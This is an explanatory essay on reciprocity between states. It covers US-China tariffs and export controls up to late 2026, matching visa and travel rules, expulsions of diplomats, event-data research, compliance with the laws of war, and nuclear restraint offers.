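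The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Five days later, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony. The earlier suspension had lasted a year, but the new one runs only until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China had left in place its general licensing requirements and a ban on exports for American military use.

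On 30 November American agencies warned companies that doing business in China had become riskier. Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that China announced export restrictions on humanoid robots the same day. China cited national security, and the timing alone is not enough to tell whether it was responding to the chip rule.

### What the tariffs cost

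In *The Return to Protectionism* (2020), Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues measured the cost of the first rounds. They compared products that the United States taxed in 2018 with products that it did not. The taxed products included steel, washing machines and other goods from countries besides China. Unlike Eastland's dairies in the cheese example, foreign sellers of the taxed goods did not cut their prices, so American buyers paid the full duty. The buyers lost $51 billion a year, or 0.27 per cent of US output. Tariff revenue and American producers' gains offset most of this, leaving a net loss of $7.2 billion, or 0.04 per cent of output.

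On these figures, the United States had gained little or nothing at foreigners' expense, so equal retaliation had little or no gain to take away. China's duties could still work by hurting American exporters, who would then press their government to give way. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that retaliation, nearly all of it Chinese, cost American farmers $27 billion in exports between mid-2018 and the end of 2019. But the US government paid farmers about $23 billion in compensation, which weakened this pressure.

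The 2025 tariffs had a similar effect on prices. Amiti and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American firms and consumers bore nearly 90 per cent of the cost. Their estimate covers tariffs on all countries, and part of the burden may shift to foreign sellers over time.

Trade also moved elsewhere. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025. Other suppliers replaced roughly two thirds of that, often at higher prices. Laptops from South-East Asia, for example, cost on average 20 per cent more than the Chinese ones they replaced. Research on the 2018–19 tariffs, also reported by Mint, found that affected American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, and borrowed more and paid higher interest in the meantime.

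These estimates leave out most of the cost of the export controls. Trade records show the prices and quantities of goods under a tariff, but nobody can observe the chips a Chinese laboratory would have bought or the cars a factory would have built with more magnets.

### Have rare-earth shipments recovered?

China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell sharply but briefly, according to Chinese customs figures. In May 2025, the month after the licences began, China shipped 1,238 tonnes worldwide, about a quarter of the figure a year earlier. Shipments rose to 3,188 tonnes in June and passed 6,000 in August. Shipments to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to 656 in October. Most of the recovery therefore came between the London meeting and the Busan truce.

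The total can hide shortages, because a licensing office can approve magnets for car makers while delaying a rarer element or an order from an arms company. In November 2026 the Trump administration was still telling Beijing to carry out its promises on rare earths immediately, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). A negotiating government has reasons to exaggerate such a complaint. But even when China grants a licence, it learns who needs which materials and can refuse the next application.

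### Did each side learn to stop?

One reading is that matching worked, because each government found out that the other could hurt it and drew back. The best evidence for this is the affiliates rule, which the United States suspended within six weeks of publishing it, after China restricted something that American factories could not replace. China gave up a specific measure in return. Neither side has since brought back its most damaging measures.

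Whether the two sides' restrictions were equal seems to have had little effect on whether they escalated. China's matching duties did not prevent further rounds of American tariffs in 2018 and 2019, or in April 2025. Its export licensing rules for gallium, germanium and graphite did not stop Washington from widening the chip controls either, perhaps because American buyers could still get enough of these materials through other countries. Rare earths were different because car factories began to run short of them within weeks. However, the Geneva talks covered both rare earths and duties of more than 100 per cent, so we can't tell from the truce which mattered more.

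The payoffs by then resembled those in the game of chicken, where a threat that deters a large first move may do too much harm to the side making it to be worth carrying out against a smaller one. This fits China's conduct in November 2026, when it threatened countermeasures over the chip rule but didn't use its most powerful one. An economist quoted in a Bloomberg report on the summit, carried by NDTV, said that Beijing needed to work with friendly officials in Washington and hold off on rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites American media reports that Trump had also put off tougher chip limits before the visit.

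Fear of another rare-earth cut-off may have kept the largest restrictions suspended, but it did not prevent the June blacklists or the rule on renting chips. Each was too small on its own to justify ending the truce. A series of such steps could still leave China much worse off, and at each step China would again have to decide whether to end the truce over a small measure.

### What voters and legislators would accept

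Governments may also keep restrictions because concessions look weak at home, though parallel survey experiments in both countries suggest that the public is less of an obstacle than this implies. Researchers told respondents that one country had cut its tariffs, and varied whether and by how much the other followed. When their own government returned the cut, 67 to 72 per cent of respondents in the United States and 77 to 84 per cent in China approved, depending on how much it gave back. Support fell sharply when the other country returned less than it had received.

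That gives leaders a reason to prefer exchanges that look equal. In September 2026 the two governments announced that each would cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of the other's goods, which Trump called "30-for-30". By late November the cuts had still not taken effect, and each side could tell its public that the other had given back too little. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry urging the United States to speed up its procedures. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products.

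The experiments were about tariffs, and people may feel differently about chips with military uses. The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that they do. Democrats won both houses of Congress partly by campaigning against prices that tariffs had raised, but they have signalled that they will press for stricter controls on chip exports. A bill already before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that this was a likely red line for Beijing. Voters may therefore make it easier for a president to lower tariffs while legislators make it harder for him to relax export controls, although China wants him to do both.

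### A threat that wears out

On a less hopeful reading, matching only bought a pause, which both governments have used to build new instruments and to reduce the dependence that made the other's threat work. The lorry game shows why this matters. Suppose a cut would gain Eastland 2 points once, and Westland's permanent answer would cost it 2 points a year at today's level of traffic. Eastland is building a railway that reduces this loss by a fifth every year, so the first year of retaliation would cost it 1.6 points. At a discount factor of 0.9, all the losses that would follow a cut this year are worth

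(0.9 × 1.6) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5.1

points now, which is enough to deter Eastland. In four years the same threat will be worth 2.1 points, and in five years 1.7, less than the gain from cutting. If both governments can foresee that date exactly, cooperation can unravel from the start, as it does when the last round is known. Uncertainty about when the railway will be ready helps to keep the threat alive. Westland, meanwhile, has a reason to use its leverage before it shrinks.

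Both countries have been trying to depend less on each other, and China has also expanded its powers to retaliate. Within a week of the Busan meeting, China told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects. In December 2025 it required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. In April 2026 it gave officials powers to act against foreign companies and countries that discriminate against its supply chains, and against states that apply their own laws abroad. The Straits Times lists these measures among the tools that China acquired during the truce. The US Defense Department had agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million in MP Materials and guarantee a minimum price for its rare earths. China included the company in its June 2026 blacklist, which may have been a response to that deal.

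The truce did not cause all of this. China has wanted its own chip industry for decades and would probably go on subsidizing one if Washington lifted every control. Such a policy is not a reciprocal restriction, but it still weakens the American threat. Tariffs alone do not explain the search for new suppliers either, since a company that has run out of magnets has a reason to diversify whatever the two governments agree. Mint points out that firms which have paid for new suppliers may keep them even after restrictions ease.

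The fall in American imports from China exaggerates how far this has gone. Laptops are easier to buy elsewhere than heavy rare earths, because China refines most of the world's heavy rare earths, including ore it imports from Myanmar. American firms needed three years, on average, to replace an ordinary Chinese supplier, and January 2027 is only 14 months after Busan. China's strong objection to the chip rule suggests that its companies still depend on American processors, even if they have to rent them in Malaysia. For now, each country can still harm the other by withholding these goods, and the truce has lasted while that has been true.

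Governments can also find new threats as old ones lose their force. The American rule of November 2026 let Washington withhold rented computing. China's planned robot controls would give it similar power in an industry it leads, and in April its officials discussed limiting exports of the most advanced equipment for making solar panels. Each new control may restore some leverage for a while, but the other side also learns from it what to start making for itself.

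## Do matching visa and travel restrictions open borders?

China's answers to American export controls had little effect until it withheld something that American factories could not replace. Entry rules are among the easiest restrictions to copy exactly, because a government needs only to give its border guards an order. But matching another country's entry rule often hurts the country that copies it more than the country that imposed it first.

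### Easy to copy, costly to keep

Czaika, de Haas and Villares-Varela (2018) point out in *The Global Evolution of Travel Visa Regimes* that governments can usually change visa rules by decree and can apply them to a single nationality. Both sides can see the fees, forms and fingerprint checks, so they do not have to argue about what an equal response would be. Neither needs inspectors, because travellers learn of a new rule at the airport. Where no treaty obliges a state to admit foreigners without a visa, its response is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, so it does not have to show that the other side broke the law.

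Identical rules can have unequal effects. If a million Eastlanders visit Westland each year and only 100,000 Westlanders go the other way, identical visa requirements burden ten times as many Eastlanders as Westlanders. That gives Westland more leverage, but its hotels also stand to lose ten times as many guests as Eastland's.

Eric Neumayer estimated in *Visa restrictions and bilateral travel* that visa requirements cut travel between two countries by 52 to 63 per cent on average. Czaika and Neumayer later used a newer database that ran to 2013 and found that a new visa requirement reduced tourist arrivals by a little over 20 per cent. The lower estimate is probably safer to rely on.

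Visas also reduce trade, because business people travel less. According to *On the detrimental impact of visa restrictions on bilateral trade*, a visa requirement on one side lowers trade between two countries by up to 19 per cent, and requirements on both sides lower it further. Czaika and Neumayer again found smaller effects. A matching tariff can take back what the first country gained at foreigners' expense, but a visa requirement brings in little from foreigners except the fee, so matching it mostly adds a second loss.

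### How often countries match

Czaika and colleagues recorded which nationalities needed a visa for each of 214 countries, every January from 1973 to 2013. Between 78 and 81 per cent of country pairs had matching rules, meaning both required visas or neither did. About 71.5 per cent of rules required a visa, so roughly 59 per cent of pairs would have matched by chance if every country had chosen independently (0.715² + 0.285²). Membership of the same regional bloc accounts for some of the other matches.

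Changes in the rules are better evidence of reciprocity. Only 1.4 per cent of the rules changed in an average year, but when one state introduced or waived a visa requirement, the most common response was for the other state to do the same. For example, the Netherlands began to require visas from citizens of Suriname in 1980, and Suriname began to require them from Dutch citizens in 1982.

Where rules stayed unequal, the weaker or more dependent country was usually the one at a disadvantage. When the Netherlands began requiring visas from Moroccans in 1984, Morocco responded by requiring them from the Dutch. France began requiring visas from Moroccans in 1986, but Morocco continued to admit the French without them. Czaika and colleagues think Moroccan businesses and elites had too much to lose from a quarrel with France.

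Two countries that both require visas count as a match for as long as they keep those requirements, so a high rate of matching does not mean that copying opens borders. The database also treats all visas alike, so a visa that requires a ten-minute online form counts as a match for one that requires an interview at a consulate.

### Brazil's fingerprints and visas

In January 2004 the United States began fingerprinting and photographing visitors who needed visas, including Brazilians. A Brazilian judge ordered the same treatment for Americans, and some queued for hours at the airport in Rio de Janeiro. The United States did not exempt Brazilians, and later that year it extended the checks to visitors from countries whose citizens needed no visa.

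In 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro instead waived visas for Americans, Canadians, Australians and Japanese to attract tourists, without asking for anything in return. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Reinstates Visa Requirements for US, Canada, and Australia*, the waiver brought Brazil no reciprocal benefit. About 540,000 Americans visited Brazil in 2018 and about 590,000 in 2019, when the waiver covered only the second half of the year. The pandemic makes later figures hard to interpret.

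In May 2023 the government of Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, decided to restore the visas on grounds of reciprocity (Almeida, *Brazil starts requiring visas for citizens of US, Canada, Australia*, 2025). The decision at first covered Japan as well, but Japan signed a mutual waiver later that year and its citizens stayed exempt. The United States, Canada and Australia did not sign one, and after two postponements (KPMG, *Brazil*, 2025) their citizens again needed visas from 10 April 2025.

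Brazil thus got nothing from Japan in four years of one-sided openness. A visa threat lasting a few months may then have led Japan to grant a waiver, though Japan was perhaps close to agreeing anyway. Brazil has left the same offer open to the United States. Its tourism minister, quoted in City News Service's *Brazil to end visa-free entry for US, Canadian, Australian travelers* (2025), said Brazil could reciprocate if Washington lifted its own visa requirement.

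Brazil also made its visa requirement milder than the American one. Americans apply online and pay $80.90 for a stay of up to 90 days, according to MercoPress' *Brazil* (2025), while most Brazilians applying for a first American visa have to attend an interview. This limits the damage to Brazilian tourism but also gives Americans less to complain about.

The fee is unlikely to cover what remains of that damage. If the visa deters one American in five, then of every 100 who would have come, 80 pay a total of about $6,500 and 20 stay away. The fees make up for the loss only if each missing visitor would have brought Brazil no more than about $324 in profits, wages and taxes. The cost of processing the applications lowers that threshold further.

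### Mali's bond and Mali's ban

In October 2025 the United States announced that Malians who wanted tourist or business visas might have to post a bond, a deposit of thousands of dollars that they would lose if they overstayed. Mali announced an equivalent bond for Americans. On 23 October, the day the American requirement was due to begin, the United States took Mali off its list of countries subject to the bond.

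The timing suggests that the United States dropped its bond because Mali copied it. But American officials also wanted better relations with Mali's military government, partly to cooperate against armed groups in the region, which gave them another reason to drop it.

The United States went much further two months later, when President Trump on 16 December extended an existing entry ban to citizens of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, effective 1 January 2026. Niger stopped issuing visas to Americans on 25 December, according to Pulse Kenya's *4 African countries that have banned entry for U.S. citizens* (2026), and Mali and Burkina Faso announced their own bans on 30 December. Mali's foreign ministry said it would apply "the same conditions and requirements" to Americans as Malians faced, as quoted in Pan-African News Wire's *Mali and Burkina Faso Impose Retaliatory Travel Ban on US Nationals*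 (2025). Read literally, that is also an offer to relax Mali's rule whenever the United States relaxes its own.

Washington did not take it up. The American ban on Malians was still in force at the end of October 2026 (The Rio Times, *US Entry Ban on Mali Explained*, 2026). In November, Mali was still refusing entry to Americans (Diarra, *Mali Visa and Residency for Expats in 2026*, 2026), and Burkina Faso was still withholding visas from them (The Rio Times, *Burkina Faso Visa and Residency Rules 2026*, 2026). Access has become harder for Malians, because since 1 August those whose applications the United States still accepts have had to apply in Dakar, Senegal (Journal du Mali, *Visas américains : les dossiers maliens transférés à Dakar*, 2026).

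Washington had less to lose by backing down on the bond than on the ban. The bond was part of a pilot scheme, and officials could remove a country by editing a list. The ban was a prominent presidential policy, and IBTimes UK's *US Visa Ban Update* counts 39 countries under full or partial restrictions. If Trump had exempted the countries that retaliated, the others would have had a reason to retaliate too.

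The African bans also put little pressure on American voters. The State Department already advises Americans against all travel to Mali, so few had trips to cancel. Larry Madowo, a CNN journalist quoted in Briefly News' *Mali and Burkina Faso Hit Back at Trump With Travel Ban* (2026), described the two governments as asserting their dignity against a country they could not compete with economically.

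### The European Union's unused threat

The European Union might seem better placed to match an American visa rule, since millions of Americans visit it every year. It also has had a procedure for doing so since 2013, now Article 7 of Regulation 2018/1806. If a country whose citizens enter the EU without visas requires visas from the citizens of any member state, that member notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission publishes the notification, and the procedure's deadlines run from the date of publication.

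| Time after publication | What follows |
|---|---|
| At once | The Commission negotiates with the other country |
| 90 days | The affected member may ask for visas on some categories of that country's citizens |
| 6 months | The Commission imposes such visas for up to six months, or explains why not |
| 24 months | The Commission "shall" suspend the waiver for all that country's citizens for a year |
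| 6 months after the suspension enters into force | The Commission may propose ending the waiver |

In April 2014 the European Commission published complaints from Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Poland and Romania that the United States required visas from their citizens. The two-year deadline passed on 12 April 2016, and the Commission did not suspend the visa waiver for Americans. It explained why in *State of play and the possible ways forward* (2016). American officials had said they would respond to a suspension by requiring visas from the citizens of every member state in the common visa policy. Europeans would then need at least 8 million American visas a year, at a cost of about 2.5 billion euros, and the five countries would probably be no better off.

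European consulates were not ready for a suspension either. They processed about 120,000 visa applications a year in the United States and would have had to handle about 10 million. The regulation gave them at most 90 days to prepare after the suspension entered into force.

Most EU member states already had visa-free travel to the United States, and they would have risked losing it for the benefit of five others if the EU had suspended visa-free travel for Americans. In such cases, each country would rather that another punished the defector. In 2013, 21 governments had issued a statement urging the EU's institutions to examine the political consequences before any suspension. Even the five affected members never asked the Commission for the milder measure of suspending visa-free travel only for selected groups of Americans.

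The European Parliament sued the Commission in 2021, arguing that the regulation's word "shall" left the Commission no choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Parliament v Commission* (2023). The regulation also tells the Commission to consider what the affected member state has done to obtain visa-free travel, how the Commission's own negotiations have gone and how a suspension would affect foreign relations. The Court reasoned that these instructions would be pointless if suspension were automatic.

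The ruling spared the EU a damaging dispute with Washington but weakened the EU's threat. Washington would have found an automatic suspension more credible, because the Commission could not have backed down. But if Washington had still refused to give way, the Commission would have had to carry out the threat even if doing so was a bad idea.

The threat of suspension may have had more effect elsewhere. The complaints of 2014 also covered Australia, Brunei, Canada and Japan, and the European Commission later reported that all four had granted full visa-free travel. But the Commission was negotiating with each of them throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

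With the United States, members have made progress by meeting American conditions. American law generally requires a country's visa refusal rate to be below 3 per cent before it can join the visa waiver programme. Poland joined in 2019 and Croatia in 2021. To help meet this condition, Romania refunded the visa fees of public employees, whom American consulates seldom had reason to refuse. Mediafax's *Cum a evoluat numărul de cereri pentru vize în Statele Unite* (2026) reports that about 20,000 of them had asked for a refund by May 2024.

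The United States approved Romania for its Visa Waiver Program in January 2025, then revoked the decision on 2 May, before Romanians could use it. The refusal rate for Romanian visa applicants that fiscal year was 8.41 per cent. In July 2026 Romania's interim foreign minister said that admission depended on the refusal rate, political talks and the Trump administration, according to *Romania's acceptance into Visa Waiver program depends on Trump admin* (Dumitrescu, 2026).

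The United States has meanwhile used the waiver to demand access to European databases, including fingerprints, and has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for agreements, according to Philenews' *ΕΕ* (2026). In September the Commission proposed that the EU sign a framework for these exchanges. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026) links the framework to continued participation in the waiver programme. The EU began by seeking visa-free travel for its excluded members. Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania are still excluded, and the EU is now bargaining to keep visa-free travel for the others.

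### Leverage from another field

Canada also required visas from Bulgarians and Romanians, and suspending visa-free travel for Canadians would have been impractical for the EU too. European consulates in Canada handled 30,000 applications a year and could have expected at least 2 million if Canadians had needed visas. But in 2016 Canada wanted a trade agreement with the EU, which required the consent of every member government, including Bulgaria's and Romania's.

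Bulgaria and Romania threatened to block the EU's trade agreement with Canada unless Canada lifted its visa requirements for their citizens. Canada agreed to do so at a European summit in October 2016, after overnight talks, according to Novinite's *Canada Abolishes Visas for Bulgarians As Of December 1, 2017* (2016). The two countries then dropped their objections, and Canada and the EU signed the agreement on 30 October. Canada exempted some Bulgarian and Romanian travellers in May 2017 and the rest on 1 December.

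The Government of Canada's *Canada lifts visa requirements on Romania and Bulgaria* (2017) credits high-level talks that began in 2014. The talks probably helped, but they do not explain the timing well. Six months before the deal, Canada still reported refusing about 16 per cent of applicants from both countries, well above its own limit of 4 per cent.

Bulgaria tried something similar with the United States in 2026. In May its leader, Rumen Radev, said American military aircraft could stay at Sofia airport only until the end of June because Washington had not lifted its visa requirement, according to Calea Europeană's *Bulgaria nu va mai permite staționarea avioanelor militare americane pe teritoriul său*. BNT's *Bulgaria Still Does Not Meet the Requirements For Visa-Free Travel* reports that in June American officials praised Bulgaria's progress but kept the requirement, citing a visa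 refusal rate of 5.11 per cent. The United States could presumably park its aircraft in another allied country, whereas Canada had no way around a Bulgarian veto.

More than a century earlier, Chinese merchants had used trade to protest an American entry rule. The United States had barred Chinese labourers since 1882, and its officials often mistreated the merchants and students whom the law still admitted. China could not usefully copy the ban, because few American labourers wanted to move there and treaties that foreign powers had imposed on China guaranteed Americans the right to live and trade in its ports. In July 1905 merchants in Shanghai therefore began boycotting American goods, and the boycott spread to other Chinese cities and to Chinese communities abroad.

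President Theodore Roosevelt had already responded to the threat of a boycott in June by ordering immigration officials to treat admissible Chinese travellers with courtesy, but the ban on labourers stayed. Some of the boycotting merchants had warehouses full of American goods they wanted to sell. At the end of August the Chinese government ordered an end to the agitation, and the boycott faded over the following months. Congress did not repeal the exclusion laws until 1943, when China was an ally in the war against Japan.

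### Expelling diplomats

Governments also restrict each other's officials. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a host state may expel diplomats without giving a reason, and their government usually responds by expelling the same number.

In March 2018 Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats over the poisoning of a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in Salisbury. Russia expelled 23 British diplomats three days later. The United States then expelled 60 Russians and closed a Russian consulate, and Russia responded by expelling 60 Americans and closing an American consulate. Russia went further than Britain, since it also shut the British Council's operations in Russia and later ordered more cuts in British staff. But the large exchanges of expulsions ended within weeks.

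The exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1986 took longer to settle because the two sides were counting different things. In September, the United States ordered 25 members of the Soviet mission to the United Nations to leave. In October, the Soviet Union expelled five American diplomats. The United States then expelled 55 Soviets, five to match the Soviet move and 50 to bring the Soviet embassy and consulate down to the size of the American ones. The Soviet Union expelled five more Americans and withdrew the 260 Soviet citizens who worked for the American missions as drivers, cooks and clerks. Both governments stopped there, with the same limit on their diplomatic staff even though they had expelled different numbers of people.

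Tit-for-tat expulsions of diplomats may stop because diplomats are easy to count and both governments want to keep an embassy open. Nobody lobbies for another round either, because no industry profits from expulsions the way American truck makers profited from the truck tariff in the chicken war. Expelling equal numbers makes it easier for both governments to stop, but it does not reverse the first expulsion.

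### When a copy is only a protest

These outcomes depended less on the size of the two countries than on how much the stronger side valued its restriction and whether the officials facing the other side's response had the power to lift it. The EU has one of the world's largest economies, but its threat did not change American policy, while Mali's matching bond may have. American officials could drop the bond on their own authority, just as Roosevelt could order courtesy at the ports. They could not ignore the 3 per cent limit so easily, because Congress had written it into law, and Roosevelt could not repeal exclusion.

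A matching visa requirement also puts little pressure on a country whose travellers can go elsewhere. An American who objects to Brazil's visa form is more likely to take a beach holiday in Mexico than to write to Congress about the visas Brazilians need.

A government may match a restriction even when it does not expect the other state to lift it, because its own citizens resent the insult and want a response. Countries with few visitors lose the least by protesting this way. Mali loses little by turning Americans away, whereas Morocco would have lost a great deal by turning away the French. A weak state's failure to retaliate therefore does not show that it accepts the restriction.

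A state that retaliates only in kind also lets its rival choose the issue, and a stronger rival can choose one where it has less to lose. Bulgaria and Romania could not have pressured Canada with visa requirements, but they had votes on a trade agreement that Canada wanted.

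## Do rival states answer restraint with restraint?

Tariffs and visa rules mostly show how states retaliate. When a government instead limits itself, for example by halting weapons tests, its rival can benefit without giving anything in return. Political scientists have tried for half a century to measure how often rivals respond with restraint of their own.

### Turning news into scores

Researchers study this question mainly with *event data*, which are long lists, compiled from news reports, of who did what to whom and when. They give each kind of act a number. On the scale that the American political scientist Joshua Goldstein published in 1992, a military attack scores −10, ordering a foreigner out of the country −5, and extending military aid 8.3.

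Suppose newspapers report that on one day Eastland promised to cooperate with Westland on two matters, worth 4 points each, and expelled a Westland diplomat, worth −5. Eastland's score toward Westland for that day is the average, (4 + 4 − 5)/3 = 1. The researcher also scores Westland's conduct toward Eastland each day, then looks for signs in the two series that each state responds to the other.

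Early results conflicted. In their review, Crescenzi and colleagues list studies of the great powers that found reciprocity was the general pattern, others that found it only in some relationships, and four that found none. They add that later data have given little support to Richardson's equations for arms races.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman examined forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Earlier work had mostly left China out, although American policy toward Moscow might depend on what Beijing was doing. Their research points to a fairly stable pattern in which each government mostly continued its past behavior and partly reciprocated what the others did.

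Goldstein later found that the United States and China gave back less than they received. In his model, this does little harm between states that care a lot about the future, because a partial response deters them nearly as well as a full one. This fits the earlier lorry-permit calculation, in which Westland could leave some cuts unanswered without tempting a patient neighbour to cut permits.

Frank, Obradovich and colleagues (2018) searched far more widely in *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, using news from 1995 to 2015 that software had sorted into events. Their method, convergent cross mapping, relies on the idea that if Westland responds to Eastland, Westland's scores should contain traces of what Eastland did. To estimate Eastland's conduct on a given day, the researchers found other days on which Westland's scores had followed a similar pattern and used Eastland's conduct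 on those days. If the estimates correlated at 0.25 or higher with Eastland's actual scores, they concluded that Eastland influenced Westland. They counted a pair as reciprocating if the influence ran both ways.

The study found 47 such pairs. Compared with other pairs, these states were more likely to cooperate regardless of what had just happened between them, and more likely to respond to hostility with hostility over the following day or week. They were also quicker to forgive a single hostile act. They tended to respond to statements with statements and to actions with actions. In the other pairs, a state was less likely than usual to cooperate just after its partner had cooperated, which suggests that some of these states were exploiting each other.

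Hostile states can also reciprocate in this sense. Russia and Ukraine were one of the 47 pairs, in a period that included Russia's seizure of Crimea. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) likewise found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs it studied that had been in sustained conflict.

### What the scores leave out

These patterns are weak evidence that one state's behavior causes the other's. When two presidents meet, both countries' scores rise on the same day, although neither is responding to the other. A war elsewhere can lower both scores at once. Frank and colleagues chose their method partly because it handles pairs of states within a wider network better than older methods do, but a strong enough outside shock can still make two series look as if they drive each other. States with a lot to gain from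 each other may also cooperate more and watch each other more closely, in which case reciprocity would accompany their cooperation without causing it.

The scores are also crude. *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition* notes, for example, that an American president's visit gets the same score in Vietnam as in Germany, and the same score whether the United States and the host country are restoring relations or competing.

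For this question, the most serious gap in event data is that newspapers seldom report restraint. They report a missile test, but not the days on which a government could have tested a missile and didn't. The data therefore include the announcement of a moratorium but omit most of the restraint that follows.

### Prisoners and poison gas

Restraint is easier to see in wartime, when armies have constant opportunities to break a rule. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

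Morrow's later book, which Chilton reviewed in *Gaming the Laws of War*, covers wars between states from 1899 to 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow rated how well each side complied on nine subjects, such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each was more likely to show restraint, but also more likely to answer a violation with one of its own.

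When states sign a treaty, Morrow argues, each side learns in advance what the other expects and what it will count as a violation. Signing does not change what an army gains by mistreating prisoners, but it makes the two sides less likely to disagree about who offended first, which is why contrite tit-for-tat failed in the case of the miscounted permits. Ratification may also show what a state intends. Democracies that ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to the conduct of other governments. Treaties and restraint may therefore go together partly because states that already meant to comply were more willing to sign.

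Compliance also depended on what the rule covered. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, reports that states have generally kept the ban on chemical weapons, while limits on attacking civilians have generally failed and rules on prisoners have worked in some wars but not others. Compliance was lower where individuals had more scope to break the rules. A high command can keep gas shells locked up, but it cannot watch every soldier who takes a prisoner. The enemy also cannot easily tell whether a murdered prisoner was killed under a policy or by one soldier acting alone.

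The book compares Western and Soviet prisoners held by Germany in the Second World War. About 4 per cent of the Western prisoners died in captivity, compared with 57 per cent, or more than three million, of the Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Reciprocity can explain only part of the difference in death rates, because the German leadership had planned the eastern campaign as a war of annihilation and did not take up a Soviet offer in July 1941 to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did the same.

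Retaliation against prisoners did not bring about restraint either. A Japanese law of 1942 allowed the army to execute captured airmen who had bombed Japan. A colonel later testified that the law was meant to stop the raids and frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. The raids became much heavier. On 15 August 1945, after the emperor had announced the surrender and there were no more raids to deter, the colonel's group beheaded 17 American airmen near Fukuoka.

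Chilton doubts that the pattern will hold in future wars. Almost every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so ratification no longer distinguishes one government from another, and wars between states have become rarer than civil wars.

### Starting alone

A standoff between two tit-for-tat players lasts until one of them cooperates. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to take that first step without much risk, which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT).

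Under GRIT, a government announces that it intends to reduce tension and describes a series of small steps that its rival can check. It takes each step on the promised date, whether or not the rival has responded. It invites the rival to respond but leaves the form of the response open. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival tries to exploit the situation, the government resists that attempt, no more than necessary, and then resumes the series. No step may weaken the government's ability to defend itself.

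The lorry permits show why the steps have to be small. Suppose both countries have restricted their roads for years, and Westland gets 1 point a year from this arrangement. If Westland opened its road fully while Eastland's stayed restricted, it would get −20 points in the first year, a loss of 21. If Eastland followed a year later, Westland would get 2 points a year more than under restriction from then on, which is worth 18 points at a discount factor of 0.9. Westland would therefore lose by opening fully even if Eastland were certain to follow. With a step a tenth as large, Westland would lose 2.1 points. If a response from Eastland would lead both countries to open fully the next year, the step is worth taking as long as the chance of a response is at least 12 per cent.

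Experiments give GRIT mixed support. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Wilson had pairs of students play the prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. Two of the programs retaliated, but tried cooperating again after two or three defections in a row, even if the students had not cooperated. Plain tit-for-tat drew more cooperation than either program. But Rapoport and Chammah, who had 70 pairs play 300 rounds each, found that many pairs drifted into mutual defection and later recovered, which requires one player to cooperate first. Students in a laboratory also could not explain their plan in advance, which Osgood considered essential.

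In real disputes, a mix of firmness and reciprocity may work best. According to the same review, Huth (1988) found that a state deterred attackers best if it stood firm against repeated demands while offering to match any concession.

Westland also wants to learn Eastland's intentions, and strict reciprocity makes that harder. Haynes and Yoder show why in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024). If Westland answers every cut, even a greedy Eastland has good reason to keep its road open, so Westland learns little from seeing it open. If Westland is less strict, a greedy Eastland is more likely to reveal itself, but Westland is exploited in the process.

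Suppose Westland thinks Eastland is equally likely to be friendly or greedy, and a friendly Eastland keeps its road open 90 per cent of the time.

| | Westland answers every cut | Westland lets many cuts pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a greedy Eastland keeps its road open | 80% | 20% |
| Overall chance of an open road | 85% | 55% |
| Chance that Eastland is friendly, if its road is open | 53% | 82% |

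Under the strict policy, Westland sees far more cooperation but ends up almost as unsure as it was at the start. This uncertainty may not matter for permits, which Westland can cut again next January, but it matters a great deal if Westland is deciding whether to scrap something it could not rebuild in time.

### Six offers

Since 1958 the nuclear powers have several times offered to limit themselves if a rival did the same, or have simply gone first.

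| Offer | Limit | What the rival could observe | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, Soviet Union, then US | All nuclear tests | Most explosions, but not small ones underground | All three nuclear powers stopped until September 1961 |
| June 1963, US | Tests in the atmosphere | Fallout and other signs, from abroad | Treaty signed in eight weeks |
| August 1985, Soviet Union | All nuclear tests | Most underground explosions | None; the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
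| September 1991, US | Short-range nuclear weapons | Very little | Similar Soviet withdrawals announced in eight days |
| 2019, Russia | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Launchers, but not reliably a missile's range | NATO refused; Russia ended the offer in August 2025 |
| September 2025, Russia | New START limits for one more year | Missiles and submarines, but not the warheads on them | None formally; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

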